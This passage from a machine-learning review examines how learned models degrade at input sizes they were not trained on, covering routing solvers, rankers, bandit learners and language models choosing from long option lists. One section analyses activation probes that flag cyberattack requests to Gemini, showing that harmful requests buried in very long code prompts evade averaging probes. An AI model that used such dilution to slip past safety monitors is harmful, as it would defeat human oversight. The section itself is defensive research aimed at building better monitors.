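At 200 customers, the curves extend far beyond the data. The published averages imply that the selector used log-size scaling and predicted a length of about 46, roughly 5% too low. Its choice could still be right, because it only has to rank the designs correctly, not predict their exact lengths.

The selector also compares only designs trained at the same size. It saved about 1% when designs trained on 100 customers were used on problems with 20, while switching to the standard router trained on 20 would have saved 7%. The selector is therefore mainly useful when no policy trained near the target size is available.

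### Earlier results on tours through cities

Researchers had seen failures in both directions years earlier on the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities and has no depot or demands. Joshi, Cappart and colleagues (2020), in *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization*, trained identical networks on 20, 50, 100 and 200 cities, and another on a mixture of 20 to 50. The network trained on 20 cities failed on large problems, and the one trained on 100 did poorly on small, trivially easy ones. Training on the mixture kept performance steady between 20 and 50 cities, but beyond 50 it was no better than training on 50 alone.

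Joshi and colleagues also trained a native model for 200 cities, using 12.8 million problems of that size over 500 hours. On 200-city problems, it did worse than a network trained on 20 to 50 cities, and a simple rule with no learning beat both. With a limited computing budget, a native model for large problems may be too poor to compare against, so studies of large problems measure gaps against near-optimal routes from conventional solvers. All the gaps in the rest of this section are measured this way, so they combine the error caused by the change in size with the policy's ordinary error.

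How a network combines information from neighbouring cities also mattered. Within the training range, sums, means and maxima worked equally well. On larger problems, networks that used the mean or the maximum did better than a transformer encoder, while those that used the sum did worst, because sums grow with the number of neighbours. This fits the GraphSAGE result in the delivery study, where replacing attention with a mean also improved performance in upscaling.

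Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?*, found that the damage depends heavily on the type of solver. They trained two solvers on 50-city problems and tested them on 100-city problems. DACT, which starts from a complete tour and repeatedly rearranges it, produced tours 27.5% longer than the optimum, compared with 0.66% for its native model, trained on 100 cities. Its results also varied greatly between runs on the same problem. POMO, which developed from Kool and colleagues' router and builds tours step by step, produced tours only 0.67% longer than the optimum, compared with 0.13% for its native model. POMO's tours were therefore about 0.54% longer than its native model's, close to the 0.55% that Lassoued and colleagues measured on delivery problems when going from 50 to 100 stops. DACT also encodes each city's place in the tour, so positions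 beyond those in training may have contributed to its failure, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

### From 100 customers to 1,000

A doubling of the problem size did POMO little harm, but a tenfold increase was disastrous. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Heavy Decoder*, compared it with a new design on delivery problems, after training both on 100 customers:

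| Customers | POMO | Heavy decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 200 | 4.9% | 3.3% |
| 500 | 19.9% | 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 128.9% | 4.9% |

POMO has six attention layers in its encoder and one in its decoder. It computes a vector for each stop before the route begins and reuses it for every choice. Luo and colleagues argue that these vectors come to depend on the number of stops in the training problems. Their design puts six attention layers in the decoder, which recomputes the vectors of the remaining stops before every choice. Fewer stops remain after each choice, so the network is trained on many sizes. They also trained it on random stretches of optimal routes, from 4 stops up to the full length, to add to this variety.

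The heavy decoder learns by imitating optimal routes, whereas POMO normally learns by reinforcement. To check whether this explained the result, Luo and colleagues also trained POMO by imitation on tours through cities, but it still did poorly on large problems. The training method did matter for the heavy decoder. When they trained it on 50 cities, using the same amount of computation for each method, its gap at 1,000 cities was 6.6% with imitation and 46.4% with reinforcement learning. The heavy decoder also needs a lot of computation, because it runs six attention layers before every choice, and it has trouble with much larger problems. In a later test, its gap reached 27% on tours of 10,000 cities, and it ran out of memory at 50,000.

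### The same number of candidates, but too close together

An obvious way to handle 100,000 stops with a policy trained on 100 is to show it only the 100 nearest ones. This fixes N at the training size and should remove any problem with dispersion or averaging. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Optimization for Vehicle Routing Problems*, did this with the heavy-decoder model on tours through cities. They ran it once with the original coordinates and once after mapping the 100 nearest cities onto an area like the one in training:

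| Cities | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 4.45% | 12.80% | 17.42% | 48.00% | 121.42% |
| Rescaled | 2.96% | 3.32% | 3.77% | 3.42% | 3.24% |

With the original coordinates, the policy failed even though it always had 100 candidates. If 100,000 cities are spread evenly over the square, the nearest 100 lie within a circle of radius 0.018, since π × 0.018² × 100,000 is about 100. The policy had trained on cities spread over the whole square, and here the differences between its candidates' coordinates were almost too small to matter. Stretching the patch of candidates back to its usual size removed nearly all of the growth in the gap. This separates the effect of density from that of N more cleanly than the delivery study, where the two changed together.

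Chen and colleagues also had a language model write and improve programs for the rescaling, starting from an earlier router's rule. The best program reduced the gap from 2.96% to 2.65% at 1,000 cities but only from 3.24% to 3.22% at 100,000, so the simple rule already provided most of the benefit. Summing the policy's scores over several rotated and reflected copies of each patch reduced the gap at 100,000 cities to 2.56%. Another 1,000 rounds of rebuilding random stretches of the tour reduced it to 1.63%.

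Rescaling can't make up for a weak policy. With the improved rescaling and the rotated copies, POMO's tours of 100,000 cities averaged 296.6 in length, about half the 597.8 it produced when limited to the nearest cities alone. But near-optimal tours of that size are about 226 long.

### A diffusion solver whose attention stays local

Rescaling assumes that only the nearest stops matter. A network could also learn to favor nearby stops and keep doing so on larger problems. *Size Generalization for Diffusion Routing Solvers* (Davidovitch, Meirom and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens. Its solver, ResizeCO, learns by predicting connections that have been hidden from optimal routes. For a new problem, it estimates how likely each connection between two stops is to belong to a good route, builds a route from these estimates, and improves it by exchanging a few connections at a time.

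Davidovitch and colleagues tested an encoder that adds a step before each attention layer. It combines each stop's vector with those of its nearest neighbours, giving closer ones more weight. The network computes the queries and keys from these combined vectors, so the attention weights depend on each stop's surroundings, but it still computes the values from the original vectors. They trained this encoder and an ordinary transformer on problems with 100 stops, then measured how attention varied with distance. Both gave more weight to nearby stops on problems of that size, but only the new encoder still did so with 1,000 stops.

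This is direct evidence about attention weights at an unfamiliar size, which the entropy of a policy's final probabilities can't provide. It also shows that dispersion needn't be uniform. The ordinary transformer lost its preference for the cities most likely to come next, and a sharper softmax can't restore that preference because it is no longer in the logits.

Local attention made only a modest contribution to the solver's results, however. ResizeCO isn't a test of a small-scale policy used unchanged, because after training on small problems it continues training at the target size, using the length of its own routes as the signal. Davidovitch and colleagues removed one component at a time:

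| Version | 100→500 cities | 500→1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|
| Full solver | 0.33% | 0.21% |
| Ordinary transformer encoder | 0.52% | 0.27% |
| No training at the target size | 2.71% | 0.77% |
| No training on small problems first | 2.29% | 2.75% |

Training at the target size reduced the gap far more than local attention did. Training on small problems first was just as important, which fits the difficulty Joshi and colleagues had training on 200 cities from scratch. The ordinary encoder in this comparison was also trained at the target size, which may have restored some of its lost preference. Local attention could therefore have a larger effect in a solver without that extra training.

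### How far the best methods scale

The largest increase tested without further training is from 100 stops to 100,000. On random tours, Chen and colleagues report the gap of 1.63% given above. For deliveries to 100,000 customers, they report a gap 88% smaller than the best competing learned method's 28.55%, which makes theirs about 3.3%. Their vehicles could carry 200 units with 1,000 customers and 300 with 5,000 or more, so the delivery results isolate the effect of the number of stops less strictly than the smaller study with a fixed capacity.

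Davidovitch and colleagues moved a policy from 1,000 to 10,000 customers by training it at the larger size, with capacity fixed at 50 units. Its routes were 0.1% shorter than the reference routes, which a conventional solver had taken 512 hours to find. Routes were 3.2% longer than the reference when the policy moved from 100 to 500 customers, and 2.8% longer from 500 to 1,000. In their own comparison, these were the smallest gaps of any learned solver with a similar running time.

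Both sets of results come from stops scattered evenly at random, and real maps are harder. On real-world delivery problems with more than 7,000 customers, the best version of Chen and colleagues' method had a gap of 10.5%. ResizeCO's gap was 8.6% on a group of problems with 7,000 to 15,000 customers, although it had matched the reference on random problems of about that size.

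## Do rankers, classifiers and in-context learners also fail at untrained sizes, and does mixed-size training help?

Like routing policies, document rankers and classifiers can fail at sizes they weren't trained on. A ranker can drop documents from its list, and a classifier can miss nearly every long input it should flag. Training on a mix of sizes is the most direct remedy. It works well within the range it covers, but results beyond the largest trained size depend heavily on the policy's design.

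### A ranker that leaves documents out

Many search systems first retrieve perhaps 100 documents with a fast method, then reorder them with a slower model. A listwise ranker reads several documents together and orders them. Pradeep, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2023), in *RankZephyr*, fine-tuned an open language model with 7 billion parameters to do this. Its prompt contains a query and numbered passages, and it writes out the numbers from most to least relevant. They trained it to imitate rankings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

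One version trained only on lists of 20 passages. To rank 100, the model works through them in overlapping windows, so the window size sets N. Pradeep and colleagues tried three window sizes and counted how often the model produced a properly formatted list with every passage in it exactly once. They then did the same for a version trained on lists of varying length:

| Passages per window | Trained on 20: valid list | Passages missing | Passages repeated | Mixed sizes: valid list |
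|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.91% | 0.08% | 0.01% | 100% |
| 10 | 38.74% | 48.24% | 12.05% | 100% |
| 20 | 98.86% | 0.11% | 0.80% | 99.78% |

The model trained on 20 passages produced a valid list for only 39% of windows of 10, and mixed-size training solved the problem completely. Windows of 2 caused almost no errors, although they're further from the training size. A list of two may be easier to write because it has only two valid orders. Always writing 20 numbers can't be the main cause of the errors, since that would produce repeated passages, and missing passages were four times as common as repeated ones.

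The invalid lists hardly affected ranking quality. Pradeep and colleagues measured quality with nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are near the top of the first ten. With windows of 10, the average over two sets of queries and three retrieval methods was 0.747 for the fixed-size version and 0.748 for the mixed-size one. This could happen if the ranking software adds missing passages to the end of the list and the model mostly omits the least relevant ones. The fixed-size model therefore seems to have trouble writing the list rather than judging relevance. Invalid lists would still matter in a system that discards them.

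Smaller windows still lowered the scores, because a small window can move only a few passages up the list at a time, and training can't change that. When the first stage was a simple keyword search, the fixed-size version scored 0.740 with windows of 20, 0.696 with windows of 10 and 0.577 with windows of 2. The mixed-size version declined almost as much, scoring 0.742, 0.702 and 0.584.

Pradeep and colleagues tested no windows larger than 20, so their experiment covers only downscaling, in one model from 2023.

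### How a classifier loses a request in a long prompt

An activation probe is a small classifier whose inputs are the vectors a language model computes for the tokens of a prompt. It adds little compute because the language model has to compute those vectors anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes classify each prompt as harmful or harmless, so N stays at 2 and only the input length changes.

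The training set contained about 3,200 prompts, all short compared with the long test prompts. Kramár and colleagues made the long prompts by combining single requests with large amounts of program code. They placed the harmful requests at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A probe has to combine information from all the tokens into one score for the prompt. The simplest probe scores each token and takes the mean. Suppose each of the 200 tokens in a harmful request scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags prompts with a mean above 0. In a 400-token prompt, the mean is (200 × 4 − 200)/400 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the mean is about −0.999, only 0.001 higher than without the request, so the probe doesn't flag it.

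An attention probe instead takes a softmax-weighted average, so it suffers from dispersion. To put half its weight on those 200 tokens in a 2,000-token prompt, it must give them logits that exceed the others by log(1,800/200), or 2.2. In a 900,000-token prompt, the gap must be 8.4. Training on short prompts does little to teach a probe such a large gap.

Pooling by maximum avoids this dilution. Each head of Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe scores every token and keeps only the highest score, and the probe adds up these maxima. A harmful request contributes the same amount however much code surrounds it, but each additional token is another chance for a false alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, the false-alarm rate is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000.

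As a compromise, their rolling probe computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of 10 consecutive tokens and takes the highest average. Each softmax therefore runs over 10 tokens at any prompt length, and a single odd token has less influence than in MultiMax. However, the number of stretches still grows with the prompt.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones, to search for new designs. It arrived at designs similar to MultiMax. The main error rates were:

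| Probe | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Rolling | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 9.74% | 4.76% | 1.72% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

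The two averaging probes missed most of the long harmful prompts, while the 20-head MultiMax probe caught them all but also flagged most of the harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues write that the attention probe flags too many long prompts, but their results show the opposite. The rolling probe performed well on both harmful and harmless long prompts without training on any. AlphaEvolve's design is a less clear test, because the search used some long prompts to decide which programs to keep.

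The last row of the table is close to a comparison with a native model. Training on long prompts cut the attention probe's misses from 87.88% to 1.34%, so the long prompts were not inherently too difficult for this kind of probe. But the long prompts were also mostly code, so the probe may have needed to learn about requests buried in code as well as about length.

Part of the failure may also come from the alarm threshold, which Kramár and colleagues set using short prompts. The attention probe raised no false alarms on long harmless prompts, so a lower threshold for long prompts might have caught more of the harmful ones. For the mean probe in the worked example, a lower threshold would help only if the average scores of harmless prompts varied by less than about 0.001. We can't tell from error rates at a single threshold how much of the failure a length-dependent threshold would fix.

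The rolling probe isn't better at every length. Kramár and colleagues also tested probes on ordinary classification tasks, such as identifying news topics, where the training and test texts came from the same source. They measured the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The median across tasks was 0.983 for the attention probe and 0.979 for the rolling probe, so a developer who tested only on familiar inputs would have had no reason to choose the rolling probe.

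Some full language models also did poorly on the long prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, missed 11% of the short harmful prompts and 55% of the long ones. The larger Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 9% of the short ones and 6% of the long ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 16% and 13%.

### Bandits with more arms than in training

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses one of N slot-machine arms, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. The player must balance trying new arms against returning to arms that have paid well. In-context reinforcement learning uses a trained model as the player. The model improves its choices by using the record of its past choices and rewards, while its weights stay the same.

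Algorithm Distillation trains a transformer on records of another algorithm as it learns. The transformer has one output for each arm, so it can't run with more arms without a new output layer and retraining. Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues (2024) removed this limit in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces*. Their model, Headless-AD, gives each arm a random vector and outputs a vector. It then either picks the arm whose vector is most similar to the output or samples an arm with probabilities based on similarity.

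The arm vectors are at right angles to one another, and the training program draws new ones at every step. The model therefore can't learn to associate a particular vector with a good arm and has to infer which arms are good from the rewards. The prompt begins with a list of all the arm vectors, so the model's input includes every available choice.

Sinii and colleagues trained Headless-AD on bandits with 4 to 20 arms and tested it with up to 50. They also removed parts of the design one at a time. In the table, 0 is the performance of random choice and 1 is that of Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that keeps a range of plausible payout rates for each arm, draws one rate from each range and plays the arm with the highest draw:

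| Version | 20 arms | 30 arms | 40 arms | 50 arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headless-AD | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Without the list of arms | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Vectors not at right angles | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Mixed-size training was therefore not enough to make the policy work with more than 20 arms. Without the list of arms, or with overlapping vectors, performance fell steadily as arms were added. When vectors overlap, an output that points towards one arm also raises the probability of others, and the more arms there are, the more of them are raised this way.

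But the test with 50 arms is easier than it looks. The arms' payout probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the best of n arms has an average payout probability of n/(n + 1), which is 0.95 for 20 arms and 0.98 for 50. A policy that ignored 30 of the 50 arms but always played the best of the other 20 would lose only about 0.03 per play. Headless-AD tried about 19 arms per problem on average across the test sizes. The results show that it still works when arms are added, but not that it would find a single good arm among 50 poor ones.

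Sinii and colleagues also trained a separate Algorithm Distillation model for each number of arms, and Headless-AD matched or beat these models. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Algorithm Distillation did poorly with many arms even when trained on that many. Thompson sampling is a better reference because it has no training size.

Varying the number of options in training wasn't always necessary. In a second task, an agent had to find a hidden goal on a grid, and each action was a sequence of three moves. Headless-AD trained on one set of 50 actions, then performed about as well with 75 new actions and with all 125. The random vectors still changed throughout training, which may have given the model enough variety.

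The bandit tests increased the number of options but covered 300 plays, the same as the training records. Sinii and colleagues note that Headless-AD's fixed sequence length may limit it in longer episodes. The number of actions is also limited, because each action needs a vector at right angles to all the others, and a d-dimensional space has room for only d such vectors.

### When the training inputs are too long

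Training on the longest inputs available to prevent errors on long ones can create a mismatch with shorter inputs, as it did for the router trained on 100 customers. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, found a similar effect in language models. They trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters, each on 10 billion tokens from long books. Each model read the text in windows of one fixed length, from 512 to 32,768 tokens, so models of equal size differed only in window length.

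On each group of tests, performance improved as the windows got longer, up to a point, and then declined. The best window was longer for tests with longer inputs:

| Test | Average input, in tokens | Best training window |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank (predicting text) | 28 | 512 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 65 | 2,048 |
| LAMBADA (predicting a word from a passage) | 88 | 2,048 |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 135 | 2,048 |
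| WikiSPAN (predicting Wikipedia text) | 504 | 8,192 |

The best window was 15 to 32 times as long as the average test input. This is a rough guide, since there are only five cases and each window size tested was double the previous one. The best window for Penn Treebank might also be shorter than 512, the smallest size tested. The decline appeared at all four model sizes, though even the largest model was much smaller than commercial models.

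Uzunoglu and colleagues suggest that a model trained with plenty of useful context learns to rely on it and stores less knowledge in its weights. To test this, they fine-tuned Alibaba's open Qwen3 models on exam questions. Every training prompt included eight documents, of which none, four or all eight came from the question's subject. Models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the right answer, but worse when the documents were misleading or absent. Since the number of documents was fixed in training, the difference came from their content.

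A simpler possible explanation for the decline with longer windows is that they leave less training on short inputs. A language model in training predicts every token in a window from the ones before it, so only the first 100 predictions have fewer than 100 tokens to work from. These make up 20% of all predictions with windows of 512 tokens and 0.3% with windows of 32,768. For the same total number of predictions, the models with the longest windows therefore made only 1/64 as many from inputs as short as most of the tests. This size mismatch could contribute to the decline whether or not the models also store less knowledge.

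Training on short windows first did not prevent the decline. Uzunoglu and colleagues took a 259-million-parameter model trained on 512-token windows and continued training it on longer ones for 2.5 billion tokens. Performance again peaked at an intermediate length. The model may lose some of its skill on short inputs when the last stage of training contains only long windows.

Released models show a similar pattern. Phi-3 from Microsoft and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI both come in versions with shorter and longer context windows. The versions with longer windows did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons on standard tests. They had also received additional training, so window length may not be the only cause.

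### Choosing the mixture of sizes

Mixed-size training works by revealing the errors in rules that happen to be right at only one size, such as the edge-counting rule that works only on graphs with 20 nodes. The mixture should therefore include both the smallest and the largest inputs the policy will receive in use.

The way developers draw the sizes also matters. If they shorten lists of 20 by keeping each document with probability one half, about 96% of the new lists will have between 6 and 14 documents, and lists of 2 or 3 will be very rare. To cover all sizes evenly, they should first draw a size, with each size equally likely, and then choose that many documents.

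Training on equal numbers of short and long prompts may not give them equal influence. If half of the prompts have 1,000 tokens and half have 1,000,000, the long ones contain 99.9% of the tokens. Short and long prompts still count equally when training a probe, which makes one prediction per prompt, but a language model predicts every token, so the long prompts would dominate its training unless the developers reweight them.

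One option for language models is to train on half the tokens in windows of 512 and half in windows of 32,768. About 10% of predictions would then have fewer than 100 tokens of context, compared with about 20% using only the short windows and 0.3% using only the long ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained each model on a single window length at a time, so their experiments don't show whether a mixture would keep the benefits of both. They cite earlier studies in which gradually lengthening the windows produced long-context ability with less compute than using the longest windows throughout.

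A mixture doesn't automatically beat a well-chosen single size, as the results for routers trained on two sizes in turn suggest.

### What mixed sizes cost

Developers can often add smaller examples with little extra work by cutting them out of larger ones. Pradeep and colleagues took three random subsets of each list of 20 passages and kept the passages in the order GPT-4 had given them, so they needed no new rankings. This assumes that the right order of two passages doesn't depend on what else is in the list, a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The assumption is reasonable for relevance to a query but not for every task. If a developer deletes random cities from an optimal tour, the remaining order may no longer be optimal. Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by training their heavy decoder on unbroken stretches of optimal tours. Each stretch is still the shortest path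 through its own cities between its two ends, because a shorter one would also have shortened the whole tour.

Training on larger examples takes more computing resources. Training the attention probe on long prompts took 22 times the resources of training it on short ones. The vectors for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the training hardware's memory, so Kramár and colleagues had to build special software to move them in and out. Uzunoglu and colleagues' largest model took 36 hours of processor time to train with windows of 512 tokens and 118 hours with windows of 32,768, for the same total number of tokens.

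A better design can sometimes replace most of the training on long prompts. The rolling probe, trained only on short prompts, missed 3.03% of the long harmful prompts, compared with 1.34% for the attention probe trained on long ones. Their false-alarm rates on long harmless prompts were nearly equal. Kramár and colleagues had only 436 long harmful prompts for testing after removing those that overlapped with the training data, so small differences between the best probes mean little.

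### Beyond the largest training size

Training on mixed sizes can't reveal that a rule fails only above the largest training size. This fits the results on tours through cities, where training on a mixture worked no better above its largest size than training on that size alone. Raising the largest training size can still improve results on much larger inputs, as it did in Li and colleagues' lookup task, although the network still made many errors on the longest inputs.

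Headless-AD and the rolling probe went furthest beyond their training sizes without losing much accuracy, and both keep part of the calculation the same at every size. Headless-AD compares its output with each arm's vector separately, and the vectors don't overlap however many arms there are. The rolling probe never averages over more than 10 tokens. But Headless-AD still has to read a longer list when there are more arms, and the rolling probe takes its maximum over more stretches of text when the prompt is longer. A prompt much longer than a million tokens would therefore give the probe more chances to raise a false alarm.

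## Why do language models choose worse from longer lists of options?

Language models also choose less accurately as the list of options gets longer. Outsiders have no native models to test against, so they need to compare them with a fixed-noise chooser instead. Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) provide detailed data for this comparison in *Overwhelmed by Choice*. They gave each model a question and a numbered list with exactly one right answer, and the model replied with a number.

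### From 5 options to 640

The length of an option varies greatly between their tasks:

| Task | Options | Tokens per option | Tokens at N = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Passages for a search query | 80 | 12,763 |
| HotpotQA | Passages for a question that takes several steps to answer | 90 | 14,435 |
| MIMIC | Diagnoses for a hospital patient | 116 | 18,642 |
| Scientific papers | Categories for a paper | 9 | 1,414 |
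| Amazon-3M | Product categories | 14 | 2,230 |
| MMLU-Pro | Answers to an exam question | 11 | 2,203 |

Lin and colleagues drew 200 questions for each task and tested open models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families with 5 to 160 options. Accuracy fell as the number of options grew, on every task and in every model family. When they repeated the HotpotQA test with 1,000 questions, going from 5 to 160 options reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 91.2% for Qwen3-30B, from 95.3% to 62.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 88.0% to 28.7% for Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft.

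For MIMIC, they extended the lists to 640 options and added GPT-5.4, a closed model from OpenAI. It scored 98.5% with 5 options, 77.5% with 160, 68.0% with 320 and 49.0% with 640. With 640 options, Qwen3-30B scored about 9%, Llama-3.1-8B about 2% and Phi-4-mini about 0%. At 116 tokens each, 640 options take up about 74,500 tokens, so the longest lists are also very long inputs.

### What a fixed-noise chooser would do

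Lin and colleagues didn't compare their results with a fixed-noise chooser. The predictions below are separate calculations, which fit the Luce and Gaussian formulas to each model's accuracy at N = 5 and then apply them at N = 160:

| Model and task | Measured, N = 5 | Luce, N = 160 | Gaussian, N = 160 | Measured, N = 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, HotpotQA | 99.3% | 78% | 90% | 91.2% |
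| Llama-3.1-8B, HotpotQA | 95.3% | 34% | 65% | 62.2% |
| Phi-4-mini, HotpotQA | 88.0% | 16% | 43% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4, MIMIC | 98.5% | 62% | 83% | 77.5% |
| Phi-4-mini, MIMIC | 85.0% | 12% | 37% | 9.0% |

On HotpotQA, Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-8B did about as well as the Gaussian chooser and much better than the Luce one. Llama lost 33 percentage points, while a chooser whose scoring never changed would have lost about 30 if its errors were Gaussian and about 61 if they followed the Luce form. Both models' declines can be explained without a fault that appears only in long lists.

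Phi-4-mini is the possible exception. Its accuracy at N = 160 was 14 points below the Gaussian prediction on HotpotQA and 28 points below it on MIMIC, where it was also slightly below the Luce prediction. But if its errors follow the Luce form, a chooser with fixed noise would produce roughly the same results.

The prediction for GPT-5.4 is less certain, because it rests on only three wrong answers out of 200. Fitting the Luce formula at N = 640, where the model is right about half the time, gives a steadier estimate. The right answer then has a weight of 614, against 1 for each wrong answer. With these weights, the formula predicts accuracies of 99.4% at N = 5, 79% at N = 160 and 66% at N = 320, while GPT-5.4 scored 98.5%, 77.5% and 68.0%. With 200 questions at each size, sampling error could easily account for these differences. So GPT-5.4's accuracy may halve without any change in how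 it scores options.

All these predictions assume that the added options are, on average, as hard to reject as the first few. If they are easier to reject, a fixed-noise chooser would do better than the table shows, and a size error would have to explain more of the decline.

Lin and colleagues also tried to prevent this decline in accuracy by having Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B reason step by step, criticise their first answer, study worked examples or compare options in pairs. Some of these methods raised accuracy, but it still fell as the number of options grew. A chooser with a fixed amount of noise would show the same pattern if reasoning increased the right answer's lead over the other options.

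### More text or more options?

To test whether longer prompts caused the worse choices, Lin and colleagues kept the options fixed and repeated a neutral 47-token passage up to 160 times, adding up to 7,520 tokens. On HotpotQA, the added text barely affected the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B, and Phi-4-mini gained 2.5 to 7 points. On MIMIC, all three models lost accuracy. Llama lost the most, up to 8.5 points, but this is far less than the losses from adding options.

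The padding is only as long as about 83 HotpotQA options or 65 MIMIC options, so it is shorter than the longest lists. Repetitive text that is explicitly marked as irrelevant may also be unusually easy to ignore. Tasks with short options provide better evidence: accuracy also fell on the scientific papers, where 160 options take up only about 1,400 tokens. When Lin and colleagues gave Llama longer wrong options on MIMIC, the average prompt at N = 160 grew from 13,120 to 20,075 tokens, but accuracy did not consistently get worse. The number of options therefore matters more than the amount of text, at least up to 160 options.

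### Why the right answer's lead shrinks

Lin and colleagues attribute the decline partly to what they call gold-margin collapse. They score each option by the log-probability that the model will write that option's number. The gold margin is the right answer's score minus the highest wrong answer's score. When the number of options on HotpotQA rose from 5 to 160, the average margin per token fell from 1.97 to 0.80 in Qwen3-30B, from 0.57 to −0.10 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.75 to −0.45 in Phi-4-mini.

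The right answer's lead also shrinks when the noise in each score stays fixed, because the highest wrong score rises with the number of options, N. In the Gaussian chooser fitted to Llama, the right answer's average score is 3.1 standard deviations above the wrong answers' average at every N. Its lead over the *best* wrong answer falls from 2.1 standard deviations at N = 5 to 0.4 at N = 160.

Lin and colleagues report that the margin shrinks mainly because the right answer's score drops, while the wrong answers' scores stay fairly stable. They interpret this as weakening confidence in the right answer. But the probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so the right answer's probability can fall without any change in its logit if its competitors gain as a group. In one model, the right answer's average probability fell from 0.88 to 0.44, while that of the strongest wrong answer rose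 from 0.11 to 0.22. The combined probability of the remaining, weaker answers therefore rose from about 0.01 to about 0.34, which accounts for most of what the right answer lost.

A more informative measure would be the odds between the right answer and one wrong answer that appears in both the short and the long list. In the Luce form, these odds stay constant. The gold margin can't test this because it compares the right answer with the strongest wrong answer, which is usually a different option in each list.

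### Early options win too often

Second, models favor options near the start of the list. Lin and colleagues spread the right answers evenly over all positions, so a model with no such preference should make about 20% of its choices from each fifth of the list. With 160 options on MIMIC, Qwen3-30B made 46% of its choices from the first fifth, Phi-4-mini made 69% and Llama-3.1-8B made 81%.

Such a strong preference limits accuracy by itself. Llama chose from the last four fifths of the list only 19% of the time. Its accuracy could not have exceeded 39%, even if all of those choices had been right and it had found every right answer in the first fifth.

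The models are biased towards early positions, not small numbers. When Lin and colleagues numbered the list backwards, so that the first option had the highest number, the models still favoured the options at the start.

However, a model may pick an early option because it can't find the right answer, in which case the preference would result from the difficulty rather than cause it. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues kept the wrong options the same and moved only the right answer. Llama became less likely to find it the later it appeared. This is much stronger evidence of a fault than the shrinking margin, because position doesn't affect a chooser with fixed noise.

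The effect of position also grew with N, but this doesn't show that the underlying bias grew. Take the Luce chooser fitted to Llama on HotpotQA, where the right answer has a weight of 81, and suppose that an early position triples that weight:

| Position of the right answer | Accuracy, N = 5 | Accuracy, N = 160 |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 98% | 60% |
| Late | 95% | 34% |

The same bias lowers accuracy by 3 points in the short list and 26 in the long one. A constant bias can therefore go almost unnoticed in tests with five options but lower accuracy substantially with 160. To show that the bias depends on the number of options, an experimenter would have to compare, at each N, the odds of a right answer when the correct option is early and when it is late. In this example, those odds differ by a factor of three at every N.

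Lin and colleagues also tested whether Llama would switch from a wrong option to the right answer when the right answer came late in the list. They first left out the right answer and recorded which wrong option Llama scored highest. They then inserted the right answer at different positions among 80 HotpotQA options. The later they inserted it, the lower its probability and the more often Llama still chose the original wrong option. For some stronger models, this effect weakened slightly when the right answer came at the very end.

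One possible reason for the preference is that tokens in most language models can't attend to later tokens. The vectors for the first option are therefore the same whatever options follow, while the vectors for a late option can depend on everything before it. Lin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

### Attention doesn't match the choices

Attention does not appear to determine the choice directly, because models can favour early options without giving them the most attention. Lin and colleagues compared attention with choices on HotpotQA with 80 options. Llama-3.1-8B spread its attention fairly evenly over the list, and Phi-4-mini gave more to the later options, yet both mostly chose early ones. The mismatch also appeared at other list sizes and on the scientific papers.

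Attention spread over many options is therefore not enough to explain these errors. It could still contribute to them, because a few heads may do most of the comparing, and adding up attention over many heads would hide what those few do. Attention weights also measure only how much of each value vector is added to a head's output, not whether that vector makes the model more or less likely to choose the option.

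### Gains from regrouping and reshuffling

Lin and colleagues tried two ways of reducing these errors without retraining the model. In regrouping, the model picks a winner from each of several small groups of options and then chooses among the winners. In reshuffling, the model picks an option from the full list in each of several random orders and then chooses among its picks. They report gains of roughly 20 points at N = 160 on both HotpotQA and MIMIC.

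Their detailed results for Llama on HotpotQA are less consistent:

| Method, N = 160 | Accuracy | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 57.5% | 1 |
| Regrouping | 71.0% | 42 |
| Reshuffling | 76.5% | 5.8 |

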